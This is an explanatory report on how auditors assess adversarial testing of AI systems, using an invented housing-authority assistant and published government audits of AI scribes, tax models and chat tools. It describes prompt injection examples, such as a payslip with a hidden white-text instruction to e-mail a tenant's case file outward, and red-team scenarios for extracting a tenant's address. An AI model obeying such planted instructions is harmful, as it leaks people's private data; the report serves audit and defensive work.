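# Common audit findings on the adversarial testing of AI systems: functional-only testing, missing prompt injection tests and developer-run red teaming

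## How an AI system is audited and what counts as a finding

In an audit, a reviewer compares the facts about an organisation or a system with a rule, a standard or a promise, and reports where they differ. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes auditing as systematic, independent and based on evidence. For AI systems, the facts may concern fairness, privacy, performance or security, and part of the security evidence is whether anybody has deliberately tried to make the system fail. This evidence can fall short in three ways. The team may have tested only whether the system does its job. Nobody may have tested a language model in live use for prompt injection, an attack in which a stranger's text steers the model as if it were an instruction from the owner. Or the system may have been attacked only by its own developers.

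"Assurance review" is the broadest term for any examination, by an internal or outside reviewer, that ends in a stated conclusion about a system or its controls. A control is any measure an organisation relies on to keep a risk down, from a software filter to a manager's signature. An audit is a formal assurance review. But *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for a check on a system's outcomes, mostly after launch, and "assurance" for work that also looks at how people designed, built and ran the system. Evidence about testing largely belongs to assurance in this second sense, because a reviewer who studied only a system's answers would not learn who had attacked it during testing, or how.

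The example used from here on is invented. A public housing authority runs an assistant on its website. The authority's software team built it around a language model bought from an outside company. The assistant answers tenants' questions, reads documents they upload, looks up their case files and can send e-mail. The authority is therefore both the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) and the developer of the application, while the outside company is the developer of the model. The setting is realistic, since one of the two systems on which Kim and colleagues tried their review method was a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance.

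### Who reviews, and what they look at

An organisation can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. A management system here is a set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews, not software. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives and describes a two-stage audit; he works for Schellman, an audit firm that sells these audits. In Stage 1, which takes a day or two, the auditor checks the design of the management system and whether the organisation is ready for the full audit. In Stage 2, the auditor spends one to three weeks on interviews, observation and gathering evidence about how the system runs. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits in the second and third that cover only a sample of the controls. It is more credible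 if the audit firm is accredited, which means that an outside body has reviewed the firm's methods and watched it conduct an audit. A certificate would show the housing authority's tenants that an auditor had examined how the authority governs its AI, but would not by itself show that anyone had tried to trick this particular assistant.

A supplier can instead hire a firm of certified public accountants to give an opinion on its controls. American software and cloud companies commonly get a SOC 2 report, which covers controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether they worked over a period, and it lists the auditor's tests and results, according to Blanco-Best's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*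 (2022), an appendix to a written statement on the US Department of Labor's website. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report on the platform that METR, a non-profit, uses to evaluate AI models. The accountants judged the controls suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", and they did not examine the controls of Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. The housing authority should check whether any report it gets from the company behind its model also fails to establish that the controls worked or leaves out the hosting company's controls. Sigman adds that SOC 2 has no requirements specific to AI governance, although a supplier can include AI controls in the examination.

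Public auditors examine government programmes through performance audits. In the United States they follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, which is issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The 2024 edition applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Under GAO's guidance, the objectives of such an audit are essentially questions about a programme, which auditors answer by assessing evidence against criteria. A city auditor might ask whether the housing authority had the risks of its assistant under control before tenants began to use it. If the auditor asks only whether the assistant shortened waiting times, the audit may never address adversarial testing.

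The authority's internal auditors may examine the system before any of these. They work for the organisation they examine, and they check a system's quality before launch, its compliance with outside rules and the risks to the organisation's reputation. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because organisations run them in different ways and partly because they rarely share the results externally. However, Kim and colleagues point out that outside auditors may lack access to critical data and information, such as the test logs that would settle the matter in the housing case.

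### The five parts of a finding

A finding is a reported gap between what should be and what is. GAO (2014) presents its first four parts as questions: how things should be, how they are, why the two differ, and what harm results. Auditors call the answers the criterion, condition, cause and effect. The fifth part is a recommendation.

For the housing assistant's e-mail, the criterion is the authority's written procedure, which requires a housing officer to approve every message to an outside address. The condition is that the auditor finds no approval for 14 of 60 such messages drawn from the log. The cause is that the approval screen times out after ten minutes and then releases the message. The effect is that a tenant's bank details could reach a stranger. The auditor recommends that the head of the software team change the timeout so that it deletes unapproved messages.

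The criterion is the most difficult part of a finding to establish. GAO's *Requirements*, the part of the Yellow Book on evidence and findings, allows a broad range of criteria, such as laws, regulations, contracts, standards, defined business practices and benchmarks. An auditor needs at least one of these to report a finding rather than an opinion. If no law, contract or internal policy requires the housing authority to test its own assistant against attacks, the auditor has to argue from accepted practice, and the authority can reply that such testing is not yet accepted.

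A potential effect is enough, so the e-mail finding stands even if no tenant's details have leaked. The cause needs more care. *Writing Findings*, the Louisiana Legislative Auditor's guidance for auditors of local government, defines the cause as the reason the audited body gives. GAO also suggests that auditors assess whether the evidence makes a convincing case for the stated cause. For example, the software team may sincerely believe it ran out of time, while the project plan shows that nobody ever scheduled an attack test.

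Recommendations follow from causes. According to GAO's *Report Content*, a good recommendation is specific, feasible, cost-effective and measurable, and is addressed to someone with the authority to act. "Improve the security of the assistant" meets almost none of these criteria. Under the same guidance, auditors put their findings in perspective by relating the number of instances they found to the number of cases they examined. Fourteen messages out of 60 is a different finding from fourteen out of 60,000. Likewise, a report of "three successful attacks" in an attack test means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the testers made.

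Not every audit needs all the parts. An auditor who only has to establish the current state can stop at the condition.

### A good design, a working control and the evidence for each

The approval screen failed because of its design. Messages would have gone out after ten minutes even if every housing officer had followed the procedure. If the software team repairs the timeout, the control will have a sound design, but it may still fail in practice. For instance, one officer might select 200 messages at the end of each day and approve them all unread.

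Auditors test for these two failures separately. The fullest account of how they do so is in *AS 2201*, a financial auditing standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The auditor tests design by working out whether a control would meet its objective if competent people operated it as prescribed, and tests operation by checking whether people do operate it that way and have the authority and competence to do so. Internal auditors also start with design. Under *A brief guide to assessing risks and controls*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, they test operation only if the design is sufficient.

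*AS 2201* also ranks four ways of testing a control, from weakest to strongest, by the evidence they ordinarily produce. The list below shows what each would mean for the repaired approval screen.

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Asking (inquiry) | Asks a housing officer whether she approves each message |
| Watching (observation) | Sits beside her while she does it |
| Reading records (inspection) | Goes through six months of approval logs |
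| Repeating the control (re-performance) | Creates a test message, leaves it unapproved and sees whether it goes out |

Inspecting logs ranks above observation because an observer sees only one afternoon, when the officer knows someone is looking, while the logs also cover the afternoons when nobody was. Inquiry ranks last, and under the standard it is never enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control is effective. The audit firm Linford & Co quotes a matching rule for SOC examinations, which requires the auditor to combine inquiry with inspection, observation or re-performance.

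The ranking comes from work on financial controls, so it needs some adapting for adversarial testing. Asking means that the software team tells the auditor it attacked the system. Reading means examining the test plan, the attack prompts, the assistant's responses and the record of what the team fixed. Re-performance means that the auditor, or a specialist working for the auditor, runs some of the attacks again on the current system. Re-performance matters more here than in accounting. *AS 2201* generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one that depends on a person, provided that the general IT controls around it are sound. That makes sense for a program that handles the same kind of input the same way every time, but it is much less safe for a language model, which may refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another.

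According to the standard, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. This applies especially well to adversarial testing. One document that gets the assistant to send out a case file is enough to prove that the defence can fail, but even if a hundred documents do not get it to do so, another document still might.

Two GAO rules on evidence also apply to the three gaps. The first is that a large volume of evidence does not make up for a lack of relevance, so an auditor learns almost nothing about how the assistant responds to an attacker from ten thousand correct answers about rent. The second is that evidence from a knowledgeable, credible and unbiased third party is generally more reliable than evidence from the management of the audited body or from others with a direct interest in it. A developer's own test results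 still have value under the second rule, but the auditor must find out what the developer did to make them reliable, and perhaps repeat some of the tests.

### Testing that it works and trying to break it

Functional testing checks whether a system meets its specification on the inputs users are expected to give. For example, a tester asks the housing assistant when the rent is due and compares the answer with the tenancy rules.

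Adversarial testing uses inputs chosen to make the system fail or act against its owner's wishes. For example, a tester might log in as one tenant, claim to be helping an elderly neighbour, and ask how much the neighbour owes. The tester may take such inputs from a fixed list and rerun the list on every new version.

Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people act as attackers and search for failures, changing their approach as they learn instead of following a fixed list of tests. For example, two testers might spend a week playing a violent former partner who wants a tenant's new address. When the assistant refuses a direct request, they try a forged letter from a solicitor, then ask which local office handles her case.

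Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model treats text as instructions although the text came from someone with no authority to instruct it. A tester may look for it with a fixed list of attacks or in a red-team exercise. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page, an e-mail or the output of another program. For example, a tenant might upload a payslip containing a line that tells the assistant to e-mail the case file to an outside address. The line is in white type on a white background, so the housing officer who opens the payslip doesn't see it.

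### Three findings against the housing assistant

An auditor would not normally report all three findings for the same version of the assistant. If nobody attacked the assistant during testing, there is no red team to criticise. The prompt injection finding can accompany either of the others, since a team may spend weeks provoking rude or biased answers and never upload a hostile document. Stated in one sentence each, without causes and recommendations, the findings would read as follows.

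- The authority tested the assistant only on the questions and documents it expected from tenants, and it has no evidence that anyone tried to make the assistant fail before launch.
- The authority put the assistant into service with access to case files and e-mail, and nobody tested whether text in a tenant's message or an uploaded document could take control of either.
- The software team that built the assistant also carried out its only red teaming, so the authority has no independent evidence of how the assistant holds up under attack.

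## What published audits have found about how AI systems are tested

Six public audits and inspections, published between February 2025 and October 2026, describe how government bodies in Canada, the United States and Australia check the AI systems they use. Most of their findings were more basic than the three against the housing assistant. Offices had put systems into use with no record of a test, or had relied on a vendor's assurance that a product was accurate and secure.

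### Tests of whether the system works

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a performance audit that covered January to November 2025, describes a test in the most detail. Part of the audit concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to a doctor's consultation with a patient and draft the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, held a competition to select twenty approved vendors from which doctors and other health-care providers can buy.

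Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their systems offline and sent back the notes, which medical professionals checked for accuracy and completeness. They found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented material, such as a statement that there were no masses, although masses never came up in the recordings. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

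Two recordings are enough to show that an AI scribe makes mistakes, but far too few to show how often, or with which accents and illnesses. From the auditors' description, the recordings were of ordinary consultations, so this was functional testing. An adversarial test might have included a patient who, while describing a sore back, told the software to add an opioid to the prescriptions.

These vendors made the list despite the errors because accuracy counted for very little in the scoring. The table shows five of the items Supply Ontario used to score the bids.

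| Item | Maximum points | Share of the total | Average score of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | 20 | 4% | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A vendor needed 371 of the 530 points to pass, and Supply Ontario set no minimum for any single criterion. The security criteria were worth 93 points in total. A vendor could have scored zero for security, accuracy and bias and still passed with 407 points. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to raise the weights, arguing that the scored and mandatory criteria together already gave these matters enough weight. That argument is weakened because nobody had checked the mandatory requirements at that stage, when vendors only had to attest that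 they met them.

The auditors also objected that no evaluator had watched a scribe generate a note. Each vendor signed a statement that its notes were unedited, but a vendor could still have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. This is a particular concern with generative AI because the same recording may produce a correct note on one run and a note with the wrong drug on the next. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended mandatory live demonstrations, which Supply Ontario agreed to consider.

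The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) covers 14 models that the tax office built itself and deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. The tax office uses models of this kind to identify doubtful claims for work expenses, among other things. It could not show that any of the 14 had undergone user acceptance testing, in which the staff who will rely on a system try it out and confirm that it meets their needs. It also could not show that anyone had set a level of performance for a model to reach before release.

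The tax office did have business managers' approval for all 14 models. For 12 of them, it also had a memo, signed by the head of the data science team, recording that the model ran successfully from start to finish. These memos are poor evidence that the models pick out the right taxpayers, because a model can run without crashing and still pick the wrong ones.

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had a similar problem with its records. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade news site, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters examined five AI systems that help the agency select its workload. All five were "high-impact", the federal label for AI that serves as a main basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no documented tests of data quality. Staff told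 the inspectors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use.

That answer is inquiry, the weakest kind of evidence. It may well be true, but the inspectors could not tell whether the team had tested without keeping notes or had never tested. Anyone who audits adversarial testing will face the same difficulty. A developer may remember spending an afternoon trying to trick the housing assistant, but if she did not save the prompts or the responses, the auditor can only report that there is no evidence of a test.

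The same inspector general looked at the chat applications that the IRS uses to collect tax debts. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that the inspector general recommended the agency develop a process to gauge the applications' accuracy. The housing authority had done more, since its team had at least compared the assistant's answers with the tenancy rules.

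### Taking the vendor's word

Supply Ontario asked bidders for evidence of security as well as accuracy. Bidders could send internal policies and outside audit reports, or give a date for sending them later. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors submitted no SOC report, ISO 27001 certificate (the international standard for information security) or HITRUST certificate (common in health care). Five submitted neither a threat risk assessment nor a privacy impact assessment. Supply Ontario approved all 20 based on their declarations that they had the necessary documents.

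When a vendor did send a SOC 2 report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, which are cases where a control failed the auditor's test. They did not check whether it covered any controls for AI risks, so a vendor could have sent a clean report on its passwords, backups and data centre even if no auditor had examined the scribe.

Supply Ontario has since added a requirement for a yearly SOC 2 Type 2 report to its scribe contracts. The reports will help only if someone reviews them. The Australian National Audit Office found that the Australian tax office received regular reports on the security controls of the company that hosts its AI platform but had not reviewed them for two years.

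The Ontario ministry responsible for an online identity-verification system had not challenged either of the vendor's two test reports, although both covered limited groups of people. The system will let residents prove who they are by taking a live video of themselves, which facial recognition software checks. The first report, from 2022, covered 214 people, a group the vendor itself described as "too small" and not diverse enough. The second, from 2023, covered the detection of spoofing, where an impostor presents something like a photograph or a mask in place of a live face. The people in that test came from only two age groups, 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. At the time of the audit, the ministry had no plan for more representative testing.

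The spoofing test is adversarial testing, and the vendor ran it on its own product. An auditor interested in the test's independence would have asked which tricks the testers tried, how many times they tried each one, and what share of attempts achieved the attacker's goal (the attack success rate). The Auditor General of Ontario reports none of these figures. The auditors were comparing the test with a provincial directive that calls for representative data, so they asked whose faces the vendor had used. That question was fair, since a system that wrongly rejects some groups more often than others could shut them out of public services. But the published finding concerns bias and doesn't show how hard the system is to fool.

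The ministry replied that it had since planned a phased launch with tests on diverse users and had reduced its reliance on vendors' testing. The auditors have not verified this and plan to follow up in two years.

### Systems that went into use without the checks

At the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), the problem began before any test was chosen. In May 2026, the department's inspector general, who audits it independently of its management, published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, an inspection of all 82 AI uses that the department had listed as operational. The department's rules require every computer system to have an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept the risks of running it after reviewing the evidence on its security. The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 had gone into operation without one, and that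 two of the other nine lacked some of the required supporting documents.

The inspectors attributed the problem to the department's process, which had put getting AI into use ahead of the security and governance controls in federal guidance. The department's technology office agreed with the finding and promised a process for reviewing authorizations by the end of 2026. It was also exploring a contract for outside testing and validation of AI products, but had no final date as of March 2026.

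Seventy-three of the 82 systems lacked an authorization, but that does not show how many were untested. A team may have attacked its own system thoroughly and never applied for an authorization. An official could also authorize a chatbot after reviewing its encryption and user accounts, without asking whether a malicious document could take control of it. Management still had no formal assurance that security controls were in place on the 73 systems. The inspectors wrote that the systems could be vulnerable, but they reported no breach.

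The figure of 82 is itself uncertain, because the department compiles its list by asking the owners of AI systems to report them once a year, and the inspectors could not confirm that the list was complete. The inspectors also asked for the department's assessments of eight uses that looked likely to count as high-impact, but the technology office had not performed or documented those assessments as required.

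The Australian tax office authorized the platform on which it builds and runs its models on the condition that staff would confirm that the security controls worked. Staff had not finished this when the platform went into use, and by June 2024 the remaining work was neither complete nor planned. The Australian National Audit Office links this work to a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a computer system, because the platform's privacy assessment depended on one.

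This is the closest any of the six audits comes to finding that nobody had attacked a system before it went live. However, a penetration test of a platform targets its accounts, networks and stored data. The testers might have shown that an intruder could copy taxpayers' records and still not have learned whether a taxpayer could word a false expense claim so that the model let it through.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, tested an AI scribe like those in Ontario before using it. VA classed the scribe as high-impact, so rules from the White House budget office required testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. But VA also gave its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that they could use with patients' information. It did not class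 these as high-impact, so the testing requirement did not apply to them.

VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) showed that staff were using the chat tools for much the same work as the scribe. Inspectors classed 79 of the 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other on an internal application as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patients' care. They rejected a comparison by VA's AI leaders between the tools and a search engine, because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

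VA's leaders had some support for their position, because the budget office also tells agencies in its memo to remove unnecessary requirements that hold back innovation. One leader took this to mean that risk management should move down to "the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors answered that the same memo requires precautions in proportion to the risk. Their argument is stronger, based on the shared prompts, because a wrong drug in a patient's note does the same harm whichever program wrote it.

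An auditor of a system like this should ask for its risk classification before its test plan. Once VA had put its chat tools in the lower risk category, it was not required to test them. The housing authority could make the same mistake if it classed its assistant as a question-and-answer page and overlooked that the assistant can open case files.

VA had little chance of noticing errors afterwards. Its system for reporting threats to patient safety receives about 180,000 reports a year, but the inspectors found no mentions of AI when they searched it. The system had no category for AI, and staff could not identify which records a chat tool had helped to write, so the lack of search results is not evidence that the tools were safe.

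At the time of the VA OIG review, neither chat tool could search the web. The inspectors mention this because it left the tools with out-of-date information. VA has since said that Copilot Chat can now search the web, which means that text written by strangers can reach a tool that staff use with patients' information. None of the report's three recommendations specifically addresses this route for indirect prompt injection. In its reply, VA promised guidance by April 2027 that will include "pre-deployment performance assessments", but a department could satisfy that with functional tests alone.

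The evidence about the Pentagon is the thinnest, because it is largely officials' answers to a survey. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a National Public Radio story from October 2026, reports that GAO's auditors surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, out of more than 300 in development. The projects include tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

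Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that most respondents had at least begun to set up oversight. The criterion was also weak, since the principles come from a 2021 memo that lacks the force of a departmental instruction, as GAO's director for the review told the radio reporter. GAO's two recommendations concerned the office in charge of responsible AI, which had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

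### How close the audits come to the three findings

Ontario's evaluation of AI scribes is the clearest case of functional-only testing. Supply Ontario checked the notes that the scribes produced from ordinary consultations and asked for security paperwork, but the published account of the competition describes no attempt to make a scribe fail. The auditors did not report this as a gap. They recommended live demonstrations, minimum scores, tests for bias and better use of outside security reports. These changes would make the competition much better but would not add an adversarial test.

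None of these audits specifically reported a missing prompt injection test. The Ontario report does not contain the words "prompt injection" or "red teaming", although it covers chat tools and scribes built on generative AI. The USDA OIG recommended risk assessments and authorizations without specifying any kind of attack. Such a finding would hardly have applied in the Australian case, since a model that scores tax claims does not take instructions in ordinary language as a chatbot does.

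Developer-run red teaming does not appear as a finding either, but auditors repeatedly criticised the same lack of independence in other kinds of testing. Ontario's vendors produced their own accuracy results without the evaluators watching, and the ministry relied on the vendor's tests of the identity system. At the Australian tax office, auditors saw cases of staff reviewing their own changes to a model's code. These cases support the general worry about people checking their own work, but they do not show how much an outside team would have found that the insiders missed.

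No auditor reported that prompt injection tests were missing, but this does not show that the audited bodies had run them. The cybersecurity criteria that Ontario's auditors chose covered matters such as where data is stored, who can access it and how ministries manage their vendors. An auditor using these criteria would not necessarily ask for a log of attack prompts.

The auditors' methods also limited what they could find. The Ontario and VA teams worked mainly from documents and interviews, and neither describes any attempt to attack the products. The head of the Australian National Audit Office says her office is concentrating on governance because it is still building the skills for more technical audits of how AI tools behave in practice. Public auditors can do such work, as GAO did in a covert test of chatbots, but in these six audits they mostly examined records.

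Missing records can still suggest what other testing was not done. A department that skips a compulsory authorization seems unlikely to have commissioned a voluntary red team, and an agency that cannot produce an ordinary data test probably has no attack log either. These are inferences about likelihood, which a cautious auditor would use to decide where to look first.

### How common the findings are

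The public evidence is not enough to determine what share of AI systems would receive any of the three findings, because the six audits don't report how many systems auditors examined for adversarial testing or how many of those fell short. Their counts refer to different things, such as vendors without security reports, systems without authorizations and models without acceptance tests, so averaging them would be meaningless.

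The auditors also did not choose their subjects to be representative. The Australian audit office chose the tax office because the agency relies heavily on technology. The IRS inspectors examined five high-impact systems from an inventory of 225 AI uses, and VA OIG examined two chat tools. All the audited bodies are public, and a bank or a software company may test far more or far less.

Private organisations undergo audits, but outsiders rarely see the results. Companies advertise their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates but don't publish the auditor's list of nonconformities (failures to meet the standard). SOC 2 reports normally go to customers and prospective customers, who must keep them confidential. Researchers therefore have no collection of reports to search, and can't count how many of last year's mentioned prompt injection.

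Lists of the "most common nonconformities" come mainly from firms that sell help in preparing for an audit. These firms may know the subject well, but they see only their own clients, and readers who fear failing an audit are more likely to hire them. Unless a firm states how many organisations it examined, how it chose them and how many had each problem, its list reflects professional experience and does not establish how common each problem is. Industry surveys and penetration-testing statistics do contain numbers, but they cover only those who answered the survey or bought the test.

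US federal agencies are supposed to share what they learn from buying AI through a common online repository. GAO found that the agencies it reviewed were not systematically collecting these lessons, which could include contract terms on testing that had worked well. Officials at four of the agencies, including the Defense Department and VA, said they were not prepared to share lessons because their policies did not require them to collect any.

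A usable estimate of how many language-model applications are tested for prompt injection would require a random sample of those in live use. Auditors would ask every owner for the same evidence: the date of the last prompt injection test, who ran it and the results. USDA OIG came closest to this design by asking one yes-or-no question about every system on the department's list, but the question was about authorizations, and the list included only systems that their owners had reported.

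## What functional testing shows, and why teams stop there

Ontario's medical reviewers could mark the AI scribes' notes because they knew what had happened in each simulated consultation. Every functional test depends on someone knowing the right result in advance. This makes functional testing useful for measuring how often a system fails ordinary users, but a poor guide to how it behaves when someone deliberately tries to make it fail.

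### From a requirement to a pass rate

A functional test starts with a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do. The tester turns the requirement into a test case with an input, the conditions for giving it and the expected output. Programmers often write these in three steps called arrange, act and assert, as *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains. For the housing assistant, the tester creates a test tenant whose rent is due on the 1st (arrange), sends the question (act) and checks that the reply gives the right date (assert).

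A few rows of the authority's test file might look like this.

| Requirement | Input | Expected output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: give the rent date | "When is my rent due?" | The 1st of the month | Pass |
| 19: read payslips | A payslip for £1,840 | Monthly income of £1,840 | Pass |
| 27: take repair reports | "My boiler has stopped working" | A new repair request | Pass |

The pass rate is the number of cases passed divided by the number run. A language model can word the same correct answer in many ways, so a test that requires an exact match will fail good answers. Hasan and colleagues found that developers often use looser checks for this reason. A loose check might look only for the right date somewhere in the reply, so it would also pass a reply that included a neighbour's address.

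### The average case and the worst case

A pass rate is useful because it helps to estimate how often the assistant will fail in ordinary use. That rate can be written as:

p = Σ D(x) · F(x)

Here x is one possible input, meaning a message and any uploaded document. D(x) is the share of ordinary traffic that x makes up. F(x) is the probability that the assistant fails on x, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1 because a model's answers vary from run to run. Σ adds up D(x) times F(x) over every possible input. A message that almost nobody sends therefore barely affects p, unlike a question that tenants ask all day.

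An attacker cares about whether any input within reach causes harm:

w = max H(x), for all x in A

A is the set of inputs that the attacker can get to the assistant, such as anything a tenant can type or upload. H(x) is the probability that input x causes a harm the authority wants to prevent, such as releasing another tenant's case file, and w is the highest value of H(x) in A. If w is above zero, at least one input in A can cause the harm, and if w is close to 1, at least one does so almost every time. The formula omits D(x) because an attacker does not care how rarely other people send the same input.

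Suppose the authority's team runs 300 ordinary cases and the assistant passes them all. The team can't conclude that p, the ordinary failure rate, is zero. If p were 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. About 1% is therefore the 95% upper bound on p. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n cases without a failure, so 3,000 passes in a row would lower it to about 0.1%.

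The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are a random sample of what tenants send, but cases written by the software team probably aren't. Real tenants misspell words, ask three things at once and upload photographs of crumpled letters. A sample of messages from a pilot group would support the 1% figure much better.

The team would learn almost nothing about w even from a perfect sample. Suppose that one in a million ordinary inputs makes the assistant send a case file to the wrong person. For example, a tenant might innocently upload a letter in which her solicitor had asked somebody else to "please forward the full file to me". The chance that 300 random cases include such an input is about 0.03%, and the team would need about three million cases to raise it to 95%. If the assistant receives 2,000 messages a day, an ordinary tenant will trigger the fault about once every sixteen months,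 but an attacker who guesses that the assistant obeys uploaded letters can write one and trigger it deliberately.

Rare failures matter even without attackers once a system has enough users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may respond safely throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each query in a sample produces the unwanted behaviour, and use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk across up to a thousand times as many queries. The method could help the housing authority plan for growth, but a forecast from ordinary queries would not cover an attacker who writes something unlike any of them.

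A tester can get a low or a high failure rate from the same kind of system by changing where the inputs come from. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) had a language model generate comments for an automated moderator to judge, and compared the moderator's decisions with fixed rules. The moderator got 3.1% wrong when they asked for typical comments and 49.7% wrong when they asked for comments designed to make it fail. These were errors in judging rude or critical comments, so the figures don't measure the rate of security failures.

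The rule of three does not apply to attacks either. If 300 attacks fail, the team can't infer that the next one has less than a 1% chance of success, because an attacker does not choose at random from the team's list and may try again after each refusal.

### Tests that look adversarial

Teams often have tests that go beyond the ordinary case, and may offer them when an auditor asks for adversarial testing. The table shows what five common kinds of these tests would leave unanswered about the housing assistant.

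| Test | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Negative test | Upload a damaged file and check for a clear error message | Whether an undamaged file can carry hidden instructions |
| Edge case | Ask about rent for someone with two tenancies | Whether a tenant can obtain someone else's balance |
| Load test | Simulate 5,000 tenants on the first of the month | Whether a single tenant can misuse the e-mail function |
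| Accuracy benchmark | Ask 1,000 housing questions with known answers | Whether a hostile document can change those answers |
| Content-filter check | Type insults and requests for illegal advice | Whether a polite request can release a case file |

Negative tests are the easiest to mistake for attacks because the tester deliberately supplies bad input. Hasan and colleagues found them widely used in software for AI agents, systems like the housing assistant in which a language model chooses and takes actions such as sending an e-mail. But the developers mostly used them to cope with the model's unpredictability. A test with a damaged payslip doesn't simulate someone trying to get something from the authority, so it ends once the assistant has politely rejected the file.

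Content-filter checks are closer to adversarial testing, and some teams put real effort into them. The practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed tested for abusive language, sexual requests and, for some clients, any mention of a competitor's product. These tests check only the text of the reply, so the housing assistant could pass all of them while e-mailing a case file to a stranger.

Some tests are adversarial but cover only the ordinary code around the model. The open-source program browser-use, which lets a model operate a web browser, has a test that checks whether an attacker could get past the list of permitted sites by putting login text into a web address. An auditor who reported "no adversarial testing" here would be wrong, but could defend a narrower finding, for instance that nobody had tested whether a web page could cause the model to misuse a permitted site.

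### Signs of a functional-only test file

An auditor can often recognise functional-only testing from the test file before interviewing anyone. The housing authority's file would show the following signs.

- There is no threat model, which is a written account of who might attack the assistant, what they want and which inputs they control.
- No case has an attacker's goal. Every row traces back to a service that the assistant should provide, and none to something a person might try to steal or change.
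- All the inputs are cooperative. The sample payslips differ in layout and amount, but nobody has put an instruction inside one.
- The file has no criterion for a security failure. Testers mark the reply right or wrong and don't look at what else the assistant did, so a correct answer about rent passes even if the assistant also sent an e-mail that nobody had asked for.

Without a failure criterion, a test can miss a successful attack even when the inputs are hostile. If a tester uploads a payslip with a hidden instruction and records only that the assistant read the income correctly, the log will show a pass whether or not the assistant followed the instruction.

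These signs are evidence about only one file. The authority's security department or a contractor may hold other records, so the auditor has to ask before reporting that no attack test exists. A tab labelled "security" doesn't show that the authority ran attack tests, since it may contain only checks that the login page locks after five wrong passwords.

### What studies of testing practice have found

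Interviews give the best picture of how teams write and revise prompts, the instructions that steer a model. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Most of the practitioners built products around another company's model, as the housing authority did. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying out the system informally and judging by feel whether the answers were good. Eleven were trying to make their informal methods repeatable, and most of those had not got as far as they wanted.

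Fifteen of the 19 also used experts to evaluate their products, and a few called part of this work red teaming. One participant's "red teamers" looked for cases where the system could not give a reasonable answer. This helps find the product's limits, but it need not involve an attacker. An auditor who sees "red teaming" in a project plan should therefore find out what the testers were trying to achieve.

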